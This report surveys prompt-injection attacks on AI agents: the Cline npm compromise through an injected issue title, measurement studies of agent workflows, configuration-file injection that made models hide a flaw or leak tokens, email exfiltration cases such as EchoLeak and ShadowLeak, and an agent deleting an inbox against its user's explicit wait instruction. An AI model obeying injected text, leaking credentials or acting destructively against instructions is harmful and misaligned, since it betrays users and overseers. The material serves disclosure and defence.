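| Injection through an issue title | It worked in every test on the copy | An account called glthub-actions opened an issue with similar instructions in Cline's real repository on 28 January |
| Code running in the triage job | It ran in the same tests | Bargury infers it, but could not recover the attacker's scripts |
| Cache poisoning | Cline's settings allowed it | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own public tool for this attack |
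| Theft of tokens | The nightly jobs would have exposed them | Someone used the npm token on 17 February; the route by which they got it is unconfirmed |
| Unauthorised release | It was possible on npm and both extension stores | It happened on npm only |

Khan's tests may have prompted the issue of 28 January, but his post can't have, because he published it 12 days later. The copy he used for the tests was public, and from 2 January anyone who found it could read his test issues. Bargury found that the attacker's title copied their wording. Khan denies that the glthub-actions account was his. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes his statement that "a different actor" found the tests and used them to attack Cline and take its credentials.

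Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue opened. That seems too early, because the triage job didn't hold the publishing tokens and the attacker would have had to wait for a nightly run. The failed nightly jobs suggest that someone had tampered with the cache by 31 January, but they don't prove that any tokens leaked. Theft by this route after Khan's post is unlikely, since Cline removed the agent and stopped the release jobs from using the cache the same day. The theft therefore most likely happened in late January or early February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

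An unknown actor attacked eight days after Khan's post. By then Cline had removed the flaw, and the intruder needed only the token, although Snyk opens its account by saying the actor exploited "the same flaw".

It is also uncertain whether the same person stole the credentials and published the release. Bargury's post concludes with high confidence that glthub-actions did both. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), his published working notes, rates confidence in the account's role in the release as low because no direct evidence connects the two. An earlier draft in the notes raises the possibility that a third person used the stolen token. The lower confidence rating is better supported, since public records place the account in Cline's repository in January but do not identify who published the package in February.

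### What the unauthorised version did

Release 2.3.0 was the same as Cline's previous release except for its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run commands and use files on a person's computer. It is legitimate software, but people installing Cline hadn't asked for it.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes because it came from a user account and lacked the usual record linking it to Cline's pipeline. But the release stayed available for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and marked 2.3.0 as one to avoid.

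Likhith puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. Build servers also download packages, and one machine can download the same package repeatedly, so some retellings are wrong to report this as 4,000 developers' machines. Plate reports 418,545 downloads over about a month, an average of some 4,650 every eight hours, so Likhith's figure is close to the package's normal traffic. Microsoft did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

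The security firms disagree about the danger to those users. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. Plate found that the release neither installed nor started this service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". The added instruction only installed the package, which supports Plate's account. Plate saw no need for affected users to replace their passwords and keys, but Snyk advised replacing any that were accessible on an affected machine.

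Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The release didn't affect Cline's editor extensions, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of them between 21 December and 9 February.

The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, which Bargury disputes. The rating is fair for the release the intruder published, but not for the access they had. They could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords. If they also obtained a working token for an extension store, they could have sent such a program to users of Cline's extension, which Cline says has passed five million installs. Many of those users would have received it through automatic updates.

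## How common are these pipeline weaknesses, and do the attacks work in practice?

Cline was one project, and most of the other attacks described so far were demonstrations on a single workflow. Two studies from 2026 are broader. Wang and colleagues searched workflow files from more than 10,000 repositories for places where a stranger's text could reach an agent or a later script, but they attacked none of them. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues ran attacks on GitHub's real machines, but only against five workflows in repositories they had created for the tests.

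### How many projects run an agent in their pipeline

In early October 2026, *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched almost 197,000 GitHub repositories that had recent activity and at least 300 commits (saved changes). About 3% of them (6,345) had at some point contained a workflow with a coding agent, including 7.9% of repositories less than a year old and 2.6% of older ones. At the time of the search, 4,598 repositories still had one.

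The researchers estimate that 44% of adopters remove every agent workflow within a year, although some may only have moved the agent to a shared workflow in another repository, which the search would miss. Judging by their contents, 38% of current workflows review code, 34% triage issues, and only 6% write code. Code review and issue triage consist largely of reading what other people submit.

Agents are also becoming harder to count. In the second quarter of 2025, 74% of newly detected agent workflows used a vendor's ready-made action, but by the third quarter of 2026 only 42% did. Most of the others called the agent's command-line program from a script or used GitHub Agentic Workflows, which turns a plain-language description into a workflow file. Wang and colleagues found their workflows by searching for action names, so a similar search today would miss more than half of the new ones.

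### Few actions can restrict who starts them

Wang and colleagues first collected 1,033 actions from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches, then had a language model read each action's documentation and record its security properties. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Only 21 of the actions let a workflow's author restrict who can start them.

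Those 21 actions are only 2% of the total, but that figure makes the situation look worse than it is. The model classified 301 of the actions as not using a language model, and excluding them raises the share to 2.9%. More importantly, the 21 include Claude Code Action and the Codex action, which together appear in about four in ten of the workflows the researchers later analysed. The other eight of the ten most used actions have no such control, so the author of each workflow has to add one.

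### Tracing a stranger's text through a workflow

To find vulnerable workflows, Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that examines workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, an established technique in which a program marks data from an untrusted source as "tainted" and follows it to see where it ends up. TaintAWI works in six steps:

1. It looks up each action in a catalogue built from the survey. The catalogue records each action's prompt inputs, outputs, tools and access settings.
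2. It breaks the workflow file into triggers, jobs and steps, along with their conditions and permissions.
3. It builds a dependency graph. The points of the graph are steps and values, such as an issue title or a job's output. Some arrows show which step runs after which, and others show where a value goes, including from one job to another.
4. It marks every field that an outsider can write as tainted and spreads the mark along the arrows that carry values. If the mark reaches the prompt of an action with tools, TaintAWI records a Prompt-to-Agent flow.
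5. Once tainted text is in a prompt, TaintAWI treats the model's answer as tainted too, even if the answer repeats none of the outsider's words. If the answer then reaches a command that can change something, TaintAWI records a Prompt-to-Script flow.
6. It discards any path that a stranger can't start. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ignore injected instructions doesn't count as protection, because the same model reads both.

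In the Codex issue labeller, for example, the mark spreads from the issue's title to the agent's answer, and then to the command that adds labels. The workflow's user list allows everyone, so the last step keeps the path.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, which took about 12 minutes. The tool found tainted paths in 881 workflows and discarded 362 of them because an effective check kept strangers out. The researchers read the remaining 519 reports and confirmed 496, a precision of 95.6%. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and 153 had already been reported but not fixed. The outsider's text came from an issue's title or body in 429 cases. Prompt-to-Script flows appeared in 419 cases and Prompt-to-Agent flows in 103, including 26 cases that had both.

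Four existing scanners each found between 66 and 78 of the 496 cases and raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts. The comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports and none of the other scanners follows an agent's answer into a later script. The gap is much smaller for Prompt-to-Agent flows alone, where those scanners found 66 to 78 of the 103 cases. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised and found that 13 were real, so 496 is an undercount for this set of workflows.

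### A rate that depends on the action

The 496 cases amount to 3.7% of the workflows, or about one in 27. This average conceals large differences between actions.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI action (Google) | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 3% |
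| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Only the two actions with the lowest rates check by default who is calling. AI Inference has no such check, and workflows often pass its answer to a script with permission to write to the repository.

Its high rate is partly due to people copying a flawed template. GitHub's official collection of workflow templates included one that used AI Inference to summarise each new issue and then pasted the answer into a shell command. This is script injection again, except that a stranger prompts a model to write the dangerous text. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports concerned workflows that still used the old version.

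Google's example workflow for triaging issues had a different fault. Its script checked the labels the model proposed but took the issue number from the model's answer, so one malicious issue could have changed the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had copied the example or something close to it before Google fixed the fault.

### What "exploitable under our threat model" leaves out

Wang and colleagues describe the 496 cases as "exploitable under our threat model". The attacker in this model has an ordinary GitHub account and can open issues, comment and propose code, but can't edit workflows or settings. A case counts as exploitable if the attacker could start the workflow and get text to a sensitive point in it.

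The researchers established this by reading files, so they couldn't tell whether a model would follow the injected instructions. For Prompt-to-Script flows, TaintAWI assumes that anyone who can write part of the prompt can influence the answer. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a workflow still works, since it may have lost its model key or fail on every run. The harm also varies. In 62% of the cases, a stranger could run a shell command or use one of the agent's tools, but in others they could do little more than add a label or a comment.

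The researchers' attempts to notify projects suggest that many of the workflows were dormant. Of the 343 unknown cases, 156 were in repositories with neither a star (a user's bookmark) nor a record of a successful run. The researchers gave priority to the other 187. In 102 of those, the project had no private channel for reporting a vulnerability, so the researchers asked for one before giving details. They reported the other 85 in full. By the time they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. TaintAWI therefore finds faults that maintainers recognise when they look, but maintainers who didn't reply may have disagreed, neglected the report or abandoned the project.

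Effective checks protected 41% of the workflows in which TaintAWI found a tainted path. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agent workflows started by issues or comments restrict who can trigger them. The higher figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers twelve named coding agents, which do not include AI Inference, and counts workflows where an outsider's text might never have reached a prompt. Both figures overstate protection if the restrictions fail, and the GitHub App flaw that GMO Flatt Security found in Claude Code Action shows that they can. Only 55% of 327 workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`, which can expose secrets, restricted who could start them.

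### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested how an agent behaves when hostile text reaches it, which TaintAWI's analysis has to assume. For each run, their software created a temporary public repository, installed a workflow, and opened an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub ran the workflow as it would for any project. The software then checked GitHub's records for stolen credentials or other effects and deleted the repository.

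The researchers devised eleven attacks and tried them on five workflows built around products from four providers. They ran each attack five times with each model they tested on it. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow they tested, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

| Product | Instructions in a configuration file | Instructions in a pull request or issue | Running up the model bill |
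|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Codex action | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini CLI action | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Cline | Not tested | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The results in the middle column depend heavily on which model was used. Both successful attacks on the Codex action used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and both failed with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Cline was also running GPT-4o mini when it listed the owner's private repositories for a stranger. The one successful attack on Gemini in that column got two smaller models to approve a flawed change, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the flaw.

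The bill-raising attack worked on all four products, including with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It uses a very long pull request to make the agent write a very long reply, which cost the researchers $1.11 each time. Even when the agent declined, reading the text cost $0.32. Capable models may go along with the attack because it involves only extra work and nothing forbidden.

Isbarov and colleagues changed one of the five workflows before testing it. Google's published Gemini workflow starts on an ordinary pull request, but they switched it to `pull_request_target`, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Gemini results apply to this permitted but riskier arrangement, not the one Google recommends. GitHub has since made the arrangement harder to set up by accident. Version 7 of its checkout action, the standard step that copies a project's files to the runner, blocks fetching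 a stranger's code under that trigger by default, according to cremin.dev's *Checkout v7*, a copy of GitHub's notes.

The Claude and Codex workflows that review code kept the ordinary trigger, so a stranger could repeat these attacks only on a project that had loosened GitHub's default limits on access to secrets. The results show what an agent does once it is running, but not how easily a stranger can start it.

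### Configuration-file injection

Every attack in the first column of the table succeeded with at least one model. These attacks use the files where a project's owners keep standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent looks for such a file when a session starts and adds its contents to the prompt, where they stay until the session ends.

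In configuration-file injection, an outsider's contribution includes a file that the agent loads as instructions from the project's owner. The attack takes four steps:

1. The outsider opens a pull request that adds or changes one of these files.
2. The workflow's checkout step copies the project to the runner as it would look with the proposed changes, including the outsider's file.
3. The agent starts, finds the file in the usual place and loads it before reading the pull request.
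4. The agent reviews the pull request according to the outsider's instructions.

The agent still treats everything in the project's folder as coming from the project's owners. That assumption holds on a programmer's own computer, where these tools were first used, but not on a machine set up to check strangers' changes.

In one test, a pull request contained a deliberate flaw in a module that protects web forms. The module took slightly longer to check a guess at a secret code when more of the guess was correct, so an attacker could work out the code in about 8,000 attempts. Claude spotted the flaw in a normal review. After the researchers added a `CLAUDE.md` file stating that another team reviewed such comparisons, Claude described the module's code as handled appropriately. The attack stole nothing and ran no suspicious command, so a log of the agent's actions would have looked normal.

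The other tests targeted credentials. The checkout step saves the job's GitHub token on the runner so that later steps can fetch or upload code without logging in again. Before version 6, it stored the token in the project's Git settings file, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. This is harmless if no script reads the file, but an agent that can read files can find the token and post it in a comment. In the Codex workflow, an instruction in the pull request's description made GPT-4o mini do this. An option in the checkout step stops it from saving the token.

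Version 6 moved the token to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. That stops attacks that target only the old location, but in the Gemini test the injected `GEMINI.md` led the agent to a GitHub token in that folder. It also led the agent to the project's Gemini key. Gemini CLI hides the key from the commands it runs, but the agent recovered it from the program that launched them.

Some configuration files are dangerous even if the model ignores every suspicious instruction. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code that the security firm Check Point disclosed in February 2026. A project's settings file could run shell commands before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project. Another setting could redirect the program's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic has patched both. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*,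 an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw in Claude Code Action. The action read a list of extra tools from an outsider's version of the project and enabled them all, which let the outsider run code on the runner.

Vendors have started to close this route. Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action has replaced that file and its settings folder with the project's own copies, though NVD's description of the fix does not mention `CLAUDE.md`. Projects that follow the action's general version label received the fix automatically, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). Projects that name an exact version, a common precaution against tampering, have to update it themselves. Gemini CLI used to trust a project's configuration automatically whenever it ran unattended, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*. Google announced a change to this behaviour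 in April 2026.

Isbarov and colleagues expect individual results to go out of date as vendors make such fixes, but they think the underlying problem will last. Agents give these files authority because owners need some way to instruct the agents, and vendors keep adding new kinds of file. The attack also worked on a workflow that the researchers wrote for GitLab, a rival to GitHub.

### Do newer models resist?

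Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models on theft, snooping and approval attacks. Six refused every attack placed in a pull request or issue. Seven of the nine followed equivalent instructions in a configuration file, including four of the six that refused them in pull requests and issues: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both places.

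The location of the text seems to matter more than its wording. For each of two attacks, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of the malicious text and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked when placed in `CLAUDE.md`, but none worked in the pull request's description.

This is probably because vendors have trained their models to distrust instructions in the material they work on. That training helps less with a configuration file, because a model that distrusted the file would also ignore the real owner's instructions. Claude Code Action even tells the model to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`.

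These results don't show that newer models are solving the problem. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models tested from their makers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also its maker's most capable entry, and it failed both configuration-file tests. Each model faced only two such tests, and the best models now available are newer than all nine. Each attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, so the results are repeatable, but the tests didn't measure how a more persistent attacker would fare against the models that refused.

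### Why simulators miss most of these attacks

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, where a program stands in for the real tools and returns invented results, because this is cheaper than running real workflows. Isbarov and colleagues recreated ten attack tasks in three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) to see what simulators miss. They combined the tasks with five models and two kinds of job, and kept the 69 combinations, or channels, that they could run in all three simulators and on GitHub.

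On GitHub, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo missed 10 of these, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14, mainly because a simulated runner has no leftover credentials. If an injected instruction tells the agent to read the file where the checkout step saves its token, a real runner returns the token. A simulator returns nothing, so it records a failed attack even though the agent followed the instruction. Simulators can also record a success where a real attack would fail, by letting an agent send data to an outside address that a real workflow's sandbox would block.

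A simulator can have high overall accuracy and still miss every attack that works. Of the 69 attacks, 55 failed on GitHub, so a simulator that always predicted failure would be right 80% of the time. One that detected four of the 14 working attacks and raised five false alarms would be right only 78% of the time, but it would be more useful to someone looking for weaknesses. The share of working attacks that a simulator detects is therefore a better measure than overall accuracy.

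The 71.4% figure is rough because it is based on only 14 successful attacks, and the result is consistent with a range of about 45% to 88%. The researchers also designed six of the ten tasks around things that exist only on a real runner, which simulators were bound to handle badly. The result does not discredit AgentDojo for the office-style tasks it was built for.

Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest ideas, and one was to hide instructions in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs broken builds would read them. This worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved an official release label to unreviewed code. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it needs information that GitHub leaves out for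 outsiders' pull requests.

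## What goes wrong when an agent reads a mailbox built for a person?

GitHub limits what a stranger's pull request can start, but email has no such limit, and anyone who knows an address can write to it. This is tolerable when a person reads the mail, because a strange request has no effect until that person acts on it. United Nations University notes that traditional attacks needed the victim to click a link, download a file or type a password into a fake website. Mail filters therefore look for bad links, infected attachments and the wording of known scams. There has been little reason to block an ordinary sentence, which can't hurt a person who ignores it. But an agent reading the same mailbox, or support tickets created from email, may treat that sentence as an instruction.

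Mailboxes also receive password resets and login codes, which websites send on the assumption that *only the owner reads the mailbox*. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of email agents, calls these agents a "critical root of trust for digital identity". Someone who can make an agent pass on messages may be able to reset the owner's password on another site and take over that account.

### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to a leaked document

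Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a firm that sold protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could extract this material by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which works in four steps:

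1. The outsider sends an employee an email that contains only text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the company's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Aim's email covered many common office topics, so some part of it was likely to match.
3. The prompt now contains both the outsider's instructions and the company's private information. Following the instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive details and puts them in the web address of an image.
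4. Copilot's answer includes the image. The employee's browser automatically requests it, and the request carries the details to the outsider's server.

The researchers had to get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its filter for outside links. Microsoft also let Copilot's page load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so it passed the stolen data on.

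EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or a file, although they did have to use Copilot. Data could get out through the browser, which treated Copilot's answer as trustworthy page content even though an outsider had shaped part of it. A build script that trusts an agent's output makes the same mistake. A security reviewer might reasonably have concluded that Copilot had no way to send data out because, as the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out, it couldn't send emails on its own.

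EchoLeak turned Copilot into a confused deputy. David C's rule of thumb would remove the model's access to internal documents while it reads an outsider's email. But people want a mailbox assistant because it can use both together, for example by checking a customer's complaint against an internal contract. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping external emails separate from internal documents in the prompt, and acknowledge that restricting Copilot's use of external mail makes it less useful.

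Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Ravia believes that no customer setting would have prevented the attack.

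EchoLeak is less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a working product. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks in about a dozen products, and one of them also affected Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link. The flaw was found in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

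### An approved website as the exit

On 12 January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. This attack also uses an image, but sends the data through Google. A user asks the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. One of the messages, which the user hasn't opened, contains instructions to offer the user a feedback form. The assistant creates a link to the attacker's Google Form with the contents of the user's other emails already filled in, and presents the link as an image. When the browser tries to load the image, it submits the form.

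Superhuman blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from Google Docs, which shares a web address with Google Forms. Willison (2026) identifies this rule as the root cause. Approving an address makes sense if its owner controls what happens to data sent there, but anyone can create a Google Form and read the answers. In PromptArmor's tests, a single response leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor also extracted the full text of several messages at once, including financial, legal and medical information.

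PromptArmor sent its report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released the first proper fix on Tuesday. Further fixes followed until 11 January, partly because the researchers kept finding problems in related products.

Removing Google from the approved list would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions. An injected instruction could make it visit a web address that contained the user's private mail. Other vendors' agents could also leak data through Google. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported that OpenAI's Codex leaked emails through a Google Form when a user asked it to triage their inbox. OpenAI has since fixed this.

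### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

An employer that monitors its computers has some chance of noticing when an image leaks data through a user's browser. It had no such chance with ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that investigates a question over many steps and can connect to a user's Gmail account. Radware, the security firm that discovered the flaw, reports in *ShadowLeak* that an email could contain instructions in tiny or white text that the user wouldn't notice. The agent followed the instructions by searching the inbox for private data and opening a web address that contained what it found.

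Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's computer or the employer's network. Companies often monitor outgoing traffic on the assumption that *their data leaves through their own network*. That assumption fails once an employee connects a mailbox to an outside agent, even if the agent is working normally.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Nobody has reported victims, but the attack might have left no trace in a victim's own records. The lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be if the attack had run on a company's own machines.

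### Copilot leaks in 2026

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes a new way to extract data from Copilot. The outsider's instructions arrive in a link instead of an email. The link opens the real Copilot search page on Microsoft's website, with the instructions where the search terms normally go. If an employee clicks it, Copilot carries out the instructions as though the employee had typed them.

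Copilot then searches the mailbox and puts an email's subject line in an image address. The browser requests the image before Copilot has finished making its answer safe to display. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is on the approved list and passes the data to the attacker, as Teams did in EchoLeak. People often learn to check where a link leads before clicking, but that wouldn't help because the address is Microsoft's.

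The subject line in Varonis's example contained a security code. Many services put login codes in the subject so that people can read them at a glance. An attack that steals only subject lines could therefore help someone break into another account.

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw as critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click a link. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and recorded no exploitation. Two months later, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw that Varonis had found, in which the attack also began with a crafted link, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

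Microsoft has therefore fixed at least four leaks of this kind in Copilot since July 2024. Each relied on a different weakness in how Copilot received instructions or displayed its answers. Even after these fixes, Copilot may still process an outsider's words and private mail together, so more such flaws seem likely.

### How many email agents can an outsider hijack?

In these cases, firms that sell security services demonstrated attacks on individual products. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* tested many email agents in the same way. Its researchers first tried four standard forms of prompt injection, such as telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. These succeeded in only 4.58% to 8.13% of trials, probably because they openly conflict with the user's request.

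The researchers' own method gives the agent a false fact instead of a competing instruction. The email imitates a notice from the mail system, such as a warning that the mailbox is full. It then presents the action the attacker wants, such as deleting messages, as a fix the agent must make before it can finish the user's task. Real mail systems send notices about full mailboxes and failed deliveries, so a filter that blocked all such messages would block useful ones.

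The researchers tested this method on three models from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.5). They ran each model in agents built with four open-source toolkits, using five attack emails for each of four aims, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by what happened in the test mailboxes or in the agent's reply.

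| Attacker's aim | What counted as a hijack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steal private mail | A chosen private email reached the attacker's account | 76.7% |
| Send scams | A contact received a phishing email from the victim's account | 67.5% |
| Deceive the user | The agent's answer matched the attacker's text | 79.2% |
| Disrupt the mailbox | At least ten new drafts appeared, or chosen emails disappeared | 70.8% |

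The overall success rate was 73.5%, ranging from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best existing method, which automatically refines an attack's wording, reached 33.1%, so comparing the new method with the standard attacks makes it look more exceptional than it is. Removing the false notice lowered the success rate most, to 23.1%, while removing the explanation of why the harmful action was a repair lowered it to 40.4%.

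The researchers then attacked 63 working applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software. They ran every application on Gmail with each of the six models, then ran compatible applications on ten email services with GPT-5.2. They hijacked all 870 instances they counted, but that total appears to include the 63 Gmail runs with GPT-5.2 twice, since both sets of results list the same 121 attempts for them.

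In this part of the study, a hijack meant stealing a private email that the researchers had planted. They counted the attempts needed for the first success, which averaged just under two. The 100% figure therefore means that every application was eventually hijacked. Judging by the totals, a single attempt worked slightly more than half the time. A failed attempt gives a mailbox owner little protection, because the attacker can just send another email.

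Of the 63 applications, 57 could act without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations, but the paper counts them as hijacked too. The sample includes many popular projects (41 had at least 1,000 GitHub stars) but not the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their own email services. The six models tested are older than the best current ones.

The study also tested four widely downloaded spam and phishing detectors, and each flagged only 6 to 11 of 120 attack emails. Commercial filters may do better, but the attacks reached agents through all ten email services. Telling the agent not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox lowered the attacks' success rate only to 60.6%. A prototype defense checked each claim with the mail server and whether the proposed action suited the user's task. It stopped all 480 attacks, but it was designed for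 this particular attack and may do less against other kinds of deception.

They reported the flaws to 67 vendors, of which 22 acknowledged them. The flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published.

### An inbox emptied without an attacker

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described how an agent had deleted her email. She was using OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Cline's intruder had installed on other people's machines. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It started deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

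The accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails, and Goldman (2026) reports the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. All these accounts depend on what Yue posted, but there is little reason to doubt the basic story, since she was publicly admitting what she called a "rookie mistake".

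Yue blamed the size of the real inbox. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent periodically replaces earlier parts of its session with a summary, a process called context compaction. Yue believed this had removed her instruction to wait. People are used to instructions remaining in force, since a mail rule saved in a program's settings stays there until somebody changes it, but an agent may keep an instruction only as part of a conversation that it later condenses.

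The cause isn't certain. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find beforehand. She thought she might have missed one, and added, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a less important inbox, where it behaved well. If her explanation is right, that test could not have revealed the problem, because the smaller inbox never filled the model's context. Testing on a copy of the real inbox might have revealed it without risking any mail.

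### Summarising, drafting and sending

An email agent has two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content, as soon as it starts reading. The danger then depends largely on what else the agent can do.

| What the agent may do | What an outsider's email could cause | Where a person could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A false summary, or a leak if the answer loads images or the agent can open web pages | Before acting on the summary, but not before a leak |
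| Draft replies | The same, plus misleading replies and a flood of unwanted drafts | Before sending a draft |
| Send | The same, plus private mail forwarded to strangers and scams sent to contacts | Nowhere, unless the agent has to ask first |

A summarising agent is safest if it can't open web pages and its answers appear as plain text without images or links. An outsider could still make it give a false summary, but would have no direct way to receive the user's mail. Restricting its mailbox access is not enough, since EchoLeak worked without permission to send anything.

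When an agent only drafts emails, a person who reads each draft carefully controls what gets sent, but displaying a draft can leak data before that person decides whether to send it. PromptArmor (2026) found this risk in Notion's email program, where AI-written drafts could load images from outside websites. PromptArmor reported it on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and the report was rejected five days later. After PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January, Notion contacted the firm and said the next day that a fix was in place.

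An agent that can send email can leak data by forwarding a message, without needing an image or an approved website. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, models sent phishing emails in 67.5% of trials, only slightly less often than they gave the user a false answer (79.2%), so a company can't rely on a model to fail much less often when the consequences are worse.

Permission to delete mail is separate, and none of these three jobs requires it. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access to the inbox.

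## Why do support tickets carry outsiders' instructions into internal systems?

Companies set up ticket queues so that people without access to internal systems can ask for help from people who have it. A customer describes a billing problem, and a support engineer who can see the billing records looks up the account and writes back. The engineer decides what to look up and how much to pass on, so the customer never needs an internal login.

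Software controls which tickets the customer can see and which records the engineer can open, but usually no program checks whether a reply reveals too much. Keeping company data from the customer therefore depends mostly on the engineer's judgement. An engineer can refuse a suspicious request, but an agent working under the engineer's login may carry it out.

### Access checks that still pass

Many companies connect agents to their ticket systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that lets an agent take actions in another system, such as searching tickets or adding a comment. Atlassian launched one for its products in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. These products include Jira, which tracks tickets; Jira Service Management, which adds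 a website where customers can file them; and Confluence, where staff keep internal documents.

An engineer normally connects an agent by approving it on a consent screen, which gives the agent the engineer's existing permissions. According to Atlassian, each request from the agent must also come from an approved AI tool, use a permitted login method and, if the company restricts network addresses, come from a permitted one. These checks establish which tool is connecting, from where and on whose behalf, but not who wrote the text that led the agent to make the request.

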